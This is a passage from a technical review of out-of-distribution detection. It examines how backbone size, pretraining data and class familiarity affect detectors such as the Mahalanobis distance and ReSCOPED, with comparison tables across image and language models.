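| Novel data | Detector | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| NINCO | ReSCOPED | 61.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| SSB-hard | ReSCOPED | 61.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
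| CIFAR-100 | ReSCOPED | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| House numbers | Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| House numbers | ReSCOPED | 99.4% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

Each step up in model size multiplied the number of parameters by about four and improved both detectors on all three near-OOD sets. With the Mahalanobis distance on NINCO, the share of misranked ID-OOD pairs fell from 30.0% to 20.0% and then to 9.2%, so the first step removed a third of the errors and the second more than half. On SSB-hard, the second step also removed a larger share of the errors than the first. Three sizes are too few to predict how a larger model would perform, but these results show no sign of a plateau.

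On house numbers, however, detection was slightly worse with ViT-L than with ViT-S. The share of house-number and CIFAR-10 pairs that the Mahalanobis distance misranked rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. Both test sets have at least 10,000 images, so sampling error is an unlikely cause. Barkley and colleagues do not explain the decline. It is small, but an operator who mainly expects far-OOD inputs would gain nothing from the larger model on this test.

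The three models are also not independent, because Meta trained them by distillation, with each learning to reproduce the features of the same teacher, DINOv3-7B. The comparison therefore measures how much a network of each size can learn from a very large model. Three models trained from scratch might show a different trend.

### Two detectors that come to agree

Averaged over NINCO and SSB-hard, the gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points at ViT-S to 3.7 at ViT-B and 0.5 at ViT-L. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as backbones grow. They think a larger backbone makes the differences between ID and novel images visible in both the overall spread of the features and their local structure.

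Their plots of the scores for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 partly support this. With larger backbones, the novel images move further from the centre of the ID data, which helps the Mahalanobis distance detect them. The ID images also spread out more, so the improvement does not come from the ID features forming a more compact Gaussian. ReSCOPED's scores for ID images become more concentrated and overlap less with those of novel images.

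However, the Mahalanobis distance was ahead at ViT-S, ReSCOPED at ViT-B, and the Mahalanobis distance again, barely, at ViT-L. Two curves that cross are close together near the crossing, so a small gap at one size does not prove that they have converged. The gap also didn't shrink on the small-image tests, because it was already small at every size, at most 0.4 points when averaged over all nine pairs of datasets.

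The finding also covers only two detectors, both computed from the features without labels. On large fine-tuned backbones, different kinds of scores still perform very differently. In Janiak and colleagues' tests of DeiT3-L, for example, the maximum logit had a much higher error than the Mahalanobis distance. The practical lesson is therefore limited to large frozen backbones without labels. In that setting, the Mahalanobis distance performs as well as ReSCOPED or nearly so, and it needs only the backbone's forward pass, while ReSCOPED also requires training and running a second network.

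### A check in language models

Barkley and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They averaged each model's hidden states over all the words of a text to get one feature vector per text, and fitted the same two detectors. They also tested BERT, a 2018 Google model with about 110 million parameters.

One task used CLINC150, a set of short requests to a virtual assistant, where the novel requests are those the assistant does not support. The other used SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, where the novel sentences come from other datasets. The table gives AUROC.

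| Frozen model | CLINC150: Mahalanobis | CLINC150: ReSCOPED | SST: Mahalanobis | SST: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

On CLINC150, both detectors improved with size, mostly between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest model, with its weights frozen, also beat the best fine-tuned BERT that Barkley and colleagues list (82.1%). Other measures improved less steadily. With the Mahalanobis distance, the area under the precision-recall curve for novel requests went from 61.7% to 61.4% and then to 68.3% as size increased. This area is lower when many flagged requests are in-distribution.

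On SST, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by only 1.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, with a dip in between. The older BERT, with about a thirty-sixth of the parameters, still beat Qwen3-4B with this score. Film reviews differ from other kinds of text in topic and style, so even a small model can probably tell them apart, as the smallest DINOv3 could with house numbers.

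ReSCOPED improved far more on SST, by 18.5 points. It trailed the Mahalanobis distance by 17.5 points on the smallest Qwen3 and by 0.2 on the largest. This is better evidence of convergence than the ImageNet-200 results, because the same detector was behind throughout. But on this task, a larger Qwen3 mainly helped the weaker detector and had almost no effect on the Mahalanobis distance.

### Earlier comparisons, and the choice of score

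Larger models do not reliably detect novelty better, because the benefit depends on which score the detector uses. The early evidence was already mixed. In Fort and colleagues' 2021 experiments with the Mahalanobis distance, the larger BiT network was clearly better with CIFAR-100 as ID but slightly worse with CIFAR-10 as ID. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) nevertheless lists Fort and colleagues' work and Google's 2023 report on ViT-22B, a Vision Transformer with 22 billion parameters, as evidence that larger models and datasets reliably improve results on detection benchmarks.

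The supervised backbones in Janiak and colleagues' comparison show this. The three ViTs and two DeiT3 models in the table were all trained on ImageNet-21k labels and then on ImageNet-1k labels. The ViTs take 224-pixel images. The DeiT3-B is the 384-pixel version, which is the closest match to the DeiT3-L. The numbers are FPR95 averaged over five test sets, except in the last row.

| Score | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | DeiT3-B | DeiT3-L |
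|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 57.2% | 53.7% | 44.8% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| Maximum logit | 44.4% | 40.7% | 29.8% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 53.8% | 47.7% | 34.3% | 41.1% | 35.9% |
| ViM | 41.2% | 36.1% | 25.0% | 39.8% | 39.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 51.0% | 35.7% | 25.3% | 40.7% | 36.6% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 41.6% | 38.7% | 28.2% | 38.8% | 34.2% |
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 78.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

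Among the ViTs, every score improved with each increase in model size. The plain Mahalanobis distance improved most, by almost 26 points from ViT-S to ViT-L, but size may not explain all of this. Half of its gain from ViT-S to ViT-B came from one test set, Textures, where the error fell from 70.0% to 31.9%. With unit-length vectors, the same step gained only 2.9 points. The ViT-S therefore seems to have had an unusual problem with feature length, which normalisation fixes without a larger model. How much ViT-L improves on ViT-B is also uncertain. The plain distance gained 10.4 points in these tests, but only 4.7 in Müller and Hein's measurements of what appear to be the same two checkpoints.

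The larger DeiT3 model was four to five points better at detection with the two distance-based scores, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. With the maximum logit, a confidence score, it was one point worse. The difference was larger on NINCO alone, where the Mahalanobis error fell from 48.0% to 40.2% and the maximum-logit error rose from 82.0% to 84.8%.

ConvNeXt showed the opposite pattern in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests on NINCO. Both sizes were pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels. Moving from ConvNeXt-T to the larger and more accurate ConvNeXt-B lowered the error of the maximum softmax from 54.7% to 47.2% and that of the maximum logit from 47.9% to 41.1%. But it raised the error of the Mahalanobis distance from 46.9% to 49.6% and that of ViM, the best score for ConvNeXt-T, from 37.4% to 41.5%.

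The DeiT3 result is the weaker of these two examples. Using the maximum logit on NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an error of 56.0% for the 384-pixel DeiT3-B, while Janiak and colleagues measured 82.0%. The two groups also disagreed on whether this model is more accurate than the 224-pixel version: Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it is, and Janiak and colleagues found it less accurate. Differences in how they prepared the images could explain both conflicts. The ConvNeXt example does not depend on the disputed measurements.

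### Is it size or accuracy?

Larger models usually classify better too. If better classification automatically brought better detection, increasing model size would be only one of many ways to improve detection, and classification accuracy would be enough to choose a backbone.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, made the strongest case for this view. Open-set recognition means classifying known categories while rejecting unknown ones. On small datasets, they trained one lightweight network with three methods and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones. (This is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

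They then tested a range of ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-21k classes that were not among the classifiers' labels. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 for classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for classes that did not. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, and both accuracy and detection rose with size.

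Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. With unlimited training data, minimising the usual classification loss produces a calibrated classifier, and they expect more accurate classifiers to be closer to that ideal. Low confidence should then be a better sign of an unknown class. But calibration only describes inputs from the training distribution, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on dogs and cats and still classify a fox as a cat with high confidence.

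Simple arithmetic explains some of the correlation without any theory about novel images. Let $a$ be the accuracy on ID images, $A_{\text{right}}$ the AUROC for telling correctly classified ID images from novel ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC for telling misclassified ID images from novel ones. A random ID image belongs to the first group with probability $a$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

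*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured both quantities for 56 ResNet-50s. The table gives the average of each quantity for three scores, and how much AUROC would rise if accuracy went from 76% to 86% and both quantities stayed the same. GRAM compares statistics of the features in many layers with those of ID images.

| Score | Correctly classified ID images | Misclassified ID images | Gain from 10 points of accuracy |
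|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.7% | 67.7% | 2.3 points |
| k-nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 0.5 points |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 0.0 points |

A classifier tends to be unsure about the ID images it misclassifies, so detection by maximum softmax flags many of them as novel. A more accurate model misclassifies fewer ID images, which raises its AUROC even if its scores for novel images don't improve. Nearest neighbours and GRAM depend much less on whether the classifier is right, so this effect raises their AUROC little or not at all.

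### When accuracy predicts detection

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested the link on 525 public ImageNet-1k classifiers, mostly using the maximum softmax as the confidence score. They built a separate test for each model. After removing the ImageNet-21k classes that overlap with ImageNet-1k, they measured the model's average confidence on 150 images from each remaining class. They sorted the classes by this confidence and took eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest for that model to the hardest. They measured AUROC on 50 other images from each class. Detection was close to chance for every model on its hardest group.

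Over all 525 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth, which an operator would be most likely to choose from, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. For these models, a better predictor of detection was how well the classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. The rank correlation of this measure with detection rose from 0.4–0.5 over all models to 0.54–0.77 among the most accurate fifth. An operator can compute this measure without any novel images.

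Size was not decisive in this comparison either. Some ViTs detected novel classes better than all other models, including those with the same number of parameters. Other ViTs did not have this advantage, even when trained on a similar amount of data, so the training recipe made the difference. Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained with distillation, and distillation improved detection in most of the groups. This makes it more plausible that the small DINOv3 models get some of their ability from their teacher.

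Krumpl and colleagues held model size fixed by comparing 56 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet but with different training methods. They tested 21 detectors on eight sets of novel images. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38), and declined slightly above it (−0.08). Most of the models below 76.2% were trained on images altered to fool the network, which lowers accuracy. The models above it used methods such as blending training images together.

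The decline is weak on average but was pronounced for some detectors, most of all ReAct and a similar score, SCALE. Krumpl and colleagues found that heavy regularisation compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and novel images overlap more. Detectors that rely on distances or feature statistics declined less. The particular pairing of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either alone. Detection rose and then fell as accuracy, not model size, increased, so this experiment is not evidence that a model can become too large to detect novelty.

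The conflict with Vaze and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They improved detection by training a fixed network for longer and with stronger augmentation, but that network was small and started from a low accuracy. They scored it with the maximum softmax and the maximum logit, which benefit most from higher accuracy. The strong correlation Müller and Hein found between accuracy and detection with the maximum logit came from models trained with similar recipes.

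Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to how well confidence-based scores detect novelty, provided that the models have similar architectures and training, but it is a poor guide for distance-based scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested three networks of about the same size, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, with accuracies between 86.0% and 86.3%. The table gives their FPR95 on NINCO.

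| Backbone | Accuracy | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.0% | 51.9% | 37.8% | 27.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.3% | 47.2% | 41.1% | 49.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 86.3% | 51.1% | 41.1% | 62.8% |

The two confidence scores vary by less than five points across the three networks. The Mahalanobis distance varies by 35 points, although the networks are similar in accuracy and size.

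### What changes along with size

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the number of parameters. Image resolution is a common confounder, as in the CLIP comparisons by Janiak and colleagues and by Kossen and colleagues. Resolution can have a large effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that moving the same ViT-B architecture from 224-pixel to 384-pixel images lowered its error on NINCO from 46.5% to 37.8% with the maximum logit and from 31.9% to 27.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. With 16-pixel patches, the higher resolution raises the number of patches from 196 to 576 without changing the number of layers or features.

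Developers also often tune weight decay and the learning rate separately for each model size, and both settings strongly affect the Mahalanobis distance. This may be why the supervised ViT-S did so poorly on Textures.

The DINOv3 models avoid these two problems, but their width and depth don't always increase together. ViT-B has twice as many features as ViT-S and the same number of layers, so comparing them tests width alone. ViT-L has more features and more layers than ViT-B, so the results can't show whether the added width or the added depth produced the larger gain.

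Three sizes are also too few to reveal a temporary decline in detection as models grow. Classification error can fall, rise and fall again as a network gets wider, a pattern known as double descent. If detection behaved the same way, a study that quadruples the parameters at each step could easily miss the decline. Testing this would require training one architecture at many closely spaced widths, with the depth, resolution and training recipe fixed, and measuring detection of both near and far novelty.

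DINOv3-7B's result on the 655 novel images in ImageNet's validation set doesn't extend the curve beyond ViT-L, because it comes from a different test, with a thousand ID classes instead of 200 and a score that uses labels. The effects of size and data are also hard to separate among the largest models, which have usually learned from the largest datasets. Barkley and colleagues avoid this problem by using three DINOv3 models trained on the same dataset, but this comparison doesn't test whether the ViT-L would keep its lead if all three had learned from far fewer images.

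## How much pretraining data, and what is in it

The effect of pretraining data is harder to isolate than that of model size, because larger datasets usually also cover more classes, including more of the test's "novel" classes. ImageNet-21k has about 14 million images, roughly twelve times as many as ImageNet-1k, and about 22 times as many categories, some of which common tests treat as novel. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k could therefore be better at detecting an animal outside the known classes because its features are more general, or because it learned that animal in pretraining.

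### Comparisons that change only the data

The best-controlled evidence comes from Müller and Hein's 222 label-trained ViTs, because the ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k groups covered the same range of training settings. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave the best detectors on both NINCO and the synthetic images. It also made the synthetic images easy to detect with the maximum logit, whereas models trained only on ImageNet-1k did not generally reach zero error on them with any score.

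The benefit is less consistent across architectures. In Janiak and colleagues' measurements, adding ImageNet-21k labels lowered the Mahalanobis FPR95 of a plain ViT from 45.7% to 35.7%, but raised that of EVA02-B from 37.6% to 40.8%. On EVA02-B, the FPR95 of ViM fell from 43.9% to 37.1%, and that of the relative Mahalanobis distance stayed at 40.3%. One likely reason for the small effect is that EVA02-B had already learned to fill in masked ImageNet-21k images, so the extra stage added labels but no new images. The three-point rise in Mahalanobis FPR95 is weak evidence that more labels can harm detection, because different research groups' results for this checkpoint differ by 15 points.

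More pretraining images do not guarantee better novelty detection. CLIP was trained on more than 300 times as many images as ImageNet-1k contains, yet in many of Müller and Hein's comparisons, starting from CLIP was at most slightly better than training on ImageNet-1k alone. However, all their CLIP models came from one checkpoint, and CLIP learned from captions instead of labels, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the number of images.

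Kossen and colleagues' comparison of JFT-3B with ImageNet-21k better isolates the effect of the data. Both datasets are labelled, but JFT-3B has about 3 billion images, roughly 200 times as many as ImageNet-21k. With LiT, swapping one dataset for the other changes the image features but not the rest of the procedure. Detection results were similar, and sometimes better with ImageNet-21k.

However, four of their five tests used CIFAR-10 as the ID data, which left little room for JFT to show an advantage. The result suggests that extra images add little once the pretraining data cover the ID classes. It does not apply to ID classes that ImageNet-21k lacks, such as car brands.

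Kossen and colleagues' experiment with Places365 shows how much coverage matters. They applied LiT to an image model pretrained to recognise places. Its zero-shot accuracy was 24.5% on ImageNet-1k and 27.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.6% and 48.3% for a model of the same size trained from scratch on captions. Places365 is larger than ImageNet-1k, but recognising places does not require a model to distinguish between similar objects, such as kettles and teapots. The experiment measured only classification, but a novelty detector would have to use the same features.

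### Novel to the classifier, familiar to the backbone

A class that is not among the ID labels is novel to the classifier, but it is not novel to the backbone if it appeared in the pretraining images. This often happens with pretrained backbones, and most tests check only the list of ID labels. When a developer trains the whole network on the ID data alone, a class that is novel to the classifier is usually novel to the backbone too.

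Researchers do take care to avoid this overlap when they train a detector on example outliers, because including images of the ID classes would teach it to treat ID images as outliers. *Semantic Driven Energy based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses ImageNet images as outliers for CIFAR, after removing 61,000 images in categories shared with CIFAR-10 and 267,000 in categories shared with CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues set their CIFAR record by fine-tuning public ViTs that were pretrained on ImageNet-21k with no such removal.

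The overlap is more direct in tests built for ImageNet-1k, because their novel classes often come from ImageNet-21k, as in SSB-hard and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). *ImageNet-OOD* picks 1,000 classes by hand from the close relatives of ImageNet-1k classes and drops ambiguous cases such as "aqualung", which looks too much like the ID class "scuba diver". *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) describes a larger pool of 12,563 classes, left after removing the 1,000 ID classes, every broader or narrower version of them ("bear" goes because "brown bear" is ID) and every class with fewer than 200 images. These steps keep ID objects out of the novel set, but they don't help with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has learned to name the novel classes and has probably trained on the test images.

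Web-scale datasets have no class list to check, but they are likely to contain images of nearly every common object. This includes the data used to train the self-supervised DINO models. Meta built DINOv2's training set by searching web images for ones similar to those in existing research datasets, and added ImageNet-21k itself. DINOv3's training set came mainly from public Instagram posts and also included ImageNet-21k. The SSB-hard images are therefore probably not new to either model.

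### Testing familiar novel classes

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this overlap in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They used backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so they knew which classes each backbone had seen. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of about a hundred kinds of object) or Food-101 (dishes). The familiar novel images came from 30 or 20 ImageNet-1k classes, chosen to exclude any that overlapped the ID data, such as "airliner" and "ambulance" when CIFAR-10 was ID. They took these images from ImageNet's validation and test data, so the backbone had seen the classes but not the photographs.

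They froze each backbone, trained a linear classifier on the ID classes and scored images by their maximum softmax probability. Two backbones were pretrained with labels, and the others with self-supervised methods: MoCo v2, an earlier version of the contrastive MoCo v3; BYOL, which matches two views of an image without comparing them with other images; SwAV, which matches the clusters that two views fall into; DINO; and iBOT, which adds a loss on masked patches to DINO's loss. Every column of the table except accuracy gives AUROC.

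| Backbone | Pretraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ID, CIFAR-100 novel | CIFAR-10 ID, 30 ImageNet classes novel | CIFAR-100 ID, 30 ImageNet classes novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 90.7% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 92.2% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 91.9% | 85.0% | 81.1% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% | 49.2% |
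| ViT-S | labels | 92.5% | 90.7% | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 93.8% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S | DINO | 92.3% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 56.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the self-supervised backbones trail the label-pretrained ones by two to five points. On the familiar ImageNet classes, they trail by 10 to 26 points when CIFAR-10 is ID, and three of them are near chance when CIFAR-100 is ID. Classification accuracy does not reveal these gaps, since BYOL, SwAV and iBOT classify CIFAR-10 better than their label-pretrained counterparts.

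CIFAR-100 is a poor control because most of its classes are familiar too. Miyai and colleagues count it as unfamiliar because its images are tiny and blurry, unlike ImageNet's, so their comparison mixes differences in class and sharpness. A second experiment helps to separate the two by using sharp photographs of things outside ImageNet-1k (iNaturalist plants and SUN scenes). It keeps CIFAR-10 as the ID set and uses a ResNet-50 backbone.

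| Pretraining | 30 ImageNet classes | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 95.8% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| BYOL | 86.0% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| SwAV | 81.1% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

SwAV roughly matches the label-pretrained network on plants and scenes but trails it by almost 15 points on the ImageNet classes, which suggests that familiarity with those classes causes the gap. MoCo v2 trails on all three sets. Its gap on plants and scenes is about half its gap on the ImageNet classes, so something other than familiarity accounts for much of its weakness. The label-pretrained network does six to eight points better on classes it has learned than on plants and scenes. Familiarity appears to help a backbone that learned the novel classes with labels and to hurt some that learned them without labels.

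### Why the familiar classes slip through

Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to linear separability, meaning whether a flat boundary in feature space can divide one class from the others. Pretraining with labels makes each class separable by pulling all its images together, while self-supervised pretraining does not, so images of one class can end up scattered among those of others.

In the earlier classifier of cats and dogs, the maximum softmax with the 95% cut-off flags a point only if $z_1$ lies between about −0.43 and 0.43. Suppose the backbone was pretrained on many images of teapots, and their features centre on $z_1 = 0$. If pretraining with labels has packed these features together with a standard deviation of 0.1, the detector flags practically all the teapots. If the standard deviation is 1, about two thirds fall outside the band, and the detector accepts them as confident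 cats or dogs.

A novel class can form a tight cluster and still go undetected, as foxes would if their cluster were at $z_1 = 2$, in the middle of the cats. Pretraining makes this overlap unlikely only if "fox" was one of the labels, because the loss then pushed foxes away from cats.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Miyai and colleagues illustrate it with a drawing of the decision boundaries, and their histograms show that the backbones are about equally confident on ID images but differ in confidence on familiar novel images. They do not report a measure of each backbone's separability to compare with its AUROC.

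Other scores computed from the classifier did not remove the problem. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the energy score raised the label-pretrained ResNet-50 from 95.8% to 98.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes but lowered MoCo v2 from 69.4% to 62.2%. With CIFAR-100 as ID, MoCo v2 reached 34.9% with energy, well below chance. DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the final layer, did better, with 98.6% for SwAV and 86.8% for MoCo v2. Replacing the linear layer with a three-layer network left MoCo v2 at 73.2%.

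CLIP with a linear classifier on its image features has the same weakness. With CIFAR-100 as ID and the 30 ImageNet classes as novel, a label-pretrained ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 93.4%, against 68.0% for OpenAI's CLIP and 73.5% for OpenCLIP. Both CLIP models nevertheless classified CIFAR-100 more accurately than the label-pretrained model. Miyai and colleagues suggest that nearly any natural photograph is familiar to a model trained on so much web data.

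OpenCLIP learned from about 2 billion web image-text pairs, five times as many as OpenAI's model, and was 5.5 to 12 points better on all five novel sets. This is evidence against the idea that adding familiar images steadily harms a detector. It does not prove that the extra data helped, because the two datasets were also collected and filtered differently.

### Reading the features directly

To fix this, Miyai and colleagues drop the classifier and apply the nearest-neighbour score to the frozen features. This can help because a teapot image may fall on the cat side of the classifier's boundary and still be far from every stored cat image. With either CIFAR set as ID, the change raised AUROC on the familiar classes to at least 99.95% for every backbone, including the MoCo v2 model that had performed at chance.

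Near-perfect scores like these are probably due in large part to image quality, since only the CIFAR images are blurry. When CIFAR-100 was the novel set, both sets were equally blurry, and nearest neighbours did worse than the maximum softmax on all four ResNet-50s (77.0% to 83.8%, against 84.8% to 88.3%). Caltech-101 is a fairer test of nearest neighbours because its images are ordinary photographs. There, nearest neighbours raised MoCo v2's score from 85.4% to 96.4%, but the label-pretrained network's score only from 97.5% to 97.9%.

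For both kinds of novel input, they recommend ViM, which uses both the features and the classifier. With CIFAR-100 and the 30 ImageNet classes as novel, ViM's AUROC averaged 95.1% over the four ResNet-50s, compared with 90.3% for nearest neighbours and 84.6% for the maximum softmax.

Fine-tuning the whole backbone on CIFAR-10 also closed most of the gap, raising MoCo v2 from 69.4% to 93.0%, four points behind the label-pretrained ResNet-50. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what the backbone knew about the ImageNet classes. But fine-tuning also pulls each ID class together, which could produce the same improvement without any forgetting.

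These results help explain why frozen self-supervised backbones look strong in some studies and weak in others. Barkley and colleagues used distance scores and found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 did well on near-OOD images. The weakness that Miyai and colleagues found appears mostly with confidence scores.

### Withholding a class

Removing a class from training and measuring detection again directly tests how familiarity affects detection. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) does this on scanned documents with LayoutLMv3, a model that reads both the text and the layout of a page. In the original set-up, memos were the "novel" class, but the model had trained on them and the detector's ID data included them. The table gives AUROC before and after the correction, which deleted memos and fine-tuned the model again.

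| Score | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tested variant of the Mahalanobis distance | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier given the novel labels | 100.0% | 98.5% |

The last row shows that the features separated memos perfectly, but the detectors missed memos because they had learned to treat them as normal. Switching to advertisements, a class the same model had never trained on, gave 93.6% without any retraining. A repeat with a language model and newsgroup posts showed the same pattern.

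This is a stronger kind of familiarity than pretraining gives a backbone, because the detector itself was fitted to the "novel" class. Fine-tuning LayoutLMv3 again without memos also leaves its original pretraining unchanged. The equivalent test for image backbones would delete a set of classes from ImageNet-21k or a web dataset, repeat the pretraining and compare detection on those classes. None of the image studies above does this.

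The nearest substitute is a split of NINCO by Bitterwolf and colleagues. Of its 64 novel classes, 55 also appear in ImageNet-21k and nine do not. The table gives FPR95 for two backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The last column is calculated from the results for the nine classes and for all 64.

| Backbone | Score | Nine classes outside ImageNet-21k | 55 classes inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | Maximum logit | 41.8% | 37.1% |
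| ViT-B, 384 pixels | Mahalanobis | 31.7% | 26.8% |
| SwinV2-B | Maximum logit | 58.7% | 38.2% |
| SwinV2-B | Mahalanobis | 40.1% | 66.5% |

Most models and scores did better on the classes inside ImageNet-21k. The ViT did about five points better on them with either the maximum logit or the Mahalanobis distance. SwinV2-B did 20 points better on them with the maximum logit but 26 points worse with the Mahalanobis distance. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise caution because the groups differ in difficulty as well as in size. In a group of nine classes, a single class can move the average by up to 11 points.

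### Which conclusions about scale survive

Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k were still the best detectors on the nine classes that it lacks, and the ViT with the Mahalanobis distance was best of all. General features must therefore account for some of the advantage of ImageNet-21k pretraining, but nine classes are too few to estimate how much.

The comparison between model sizes is also still valid, because all three DINOv3 models learned from the same images, so greater overlap cannot explain why ViT-L beat ViT-S. But a larger network can retain more of what it saw in pretraining, including rare classes, and the pretraining images included the SSB-hard classes. The improvement from 71.4% to 86.5% on SSB-hard might therefore come from recognising more of the novel classes, in which case it would be smaller for objects absent from the pretraining data.

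High AUROCs on CIFAR are the least likely to carry over to other uses. They measure how well a detector rejects common animals and vehicles that were in its backbone's pretraining data. This is useful if the novel inputs will be everyday objects, but a factory looking for a new kind of defect or a clinic facing an unknown disease needs to detect things that may not be in that data. They could test a backbone on classes that first appeared after the pretraining images were collected, such as newly released products, and compare its error on these with its error on older classes of similar difficulty.

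## Errors that remain at the largest scale

Larger backbones and broader pretraining data usually lower the error, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no amount of either will remove it, because detectors built on a classifier measure the wrong quantity. (This is not the Li and colleagues who studied masked modelling.) The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, contains the full experiments. The largest model they tested still has a sizeable error, but later work suggests that part of it comes from an unfair standard of comparison.

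### What the scores measure

A confidence score measures how unsure a classifier is about which ID label to assign, and a distance score measures how unusual a feature vector is. Novelty is a different quantity. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is novel, Bayes' rule gives the odds that input $x$ is novel:

$$\frac{P(\text{novel} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

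ID data help estimate $p(x \mid \text{ID})$ but contain no information about $p(x \mid \text{novel})$. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature whose mean is 0 for ID inputs and 2 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The Gaussian that best fits the ID data is centred at 0, and scoring inputs by how improbable they are under it gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the centre far to the left makes the fit far worse but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because larger values then always count as more novel.

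Confidence scores can be too low for ID images or too high for novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several ID classes, and classifiers give these photographs lower confidence. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of around 60% when they compared only these photographs with the novel images in ImageNet-OOD. A small network trained to tell CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

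Their main ImageNet example of this overconfidence is less convincing. Every confidence score they tried did about as well as chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of those images show zebras, which are in-distribution.

### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

One of the two sources of error in distance scores is indistinguishable features, where the backbone maps ID and novel inputs to the same place in feature space. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the novel class. The network reached 95% accuracy without needing to tell cats from dogs. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

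With irrelevant features, the difference between novel and ID inputs is present, but variation in other features can hide it when the Mahalanobis distance sums over hundreds of directions. Suppose a backbone has 768 independent Gaussian features, and novel inputs differ from ID inputs only by a shift of three standard deviations in one of them. A distance computed from that feature alone has an AUROC of 97%. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 56% over all 768 features, and about 76% over 32 features that include the shifted one.

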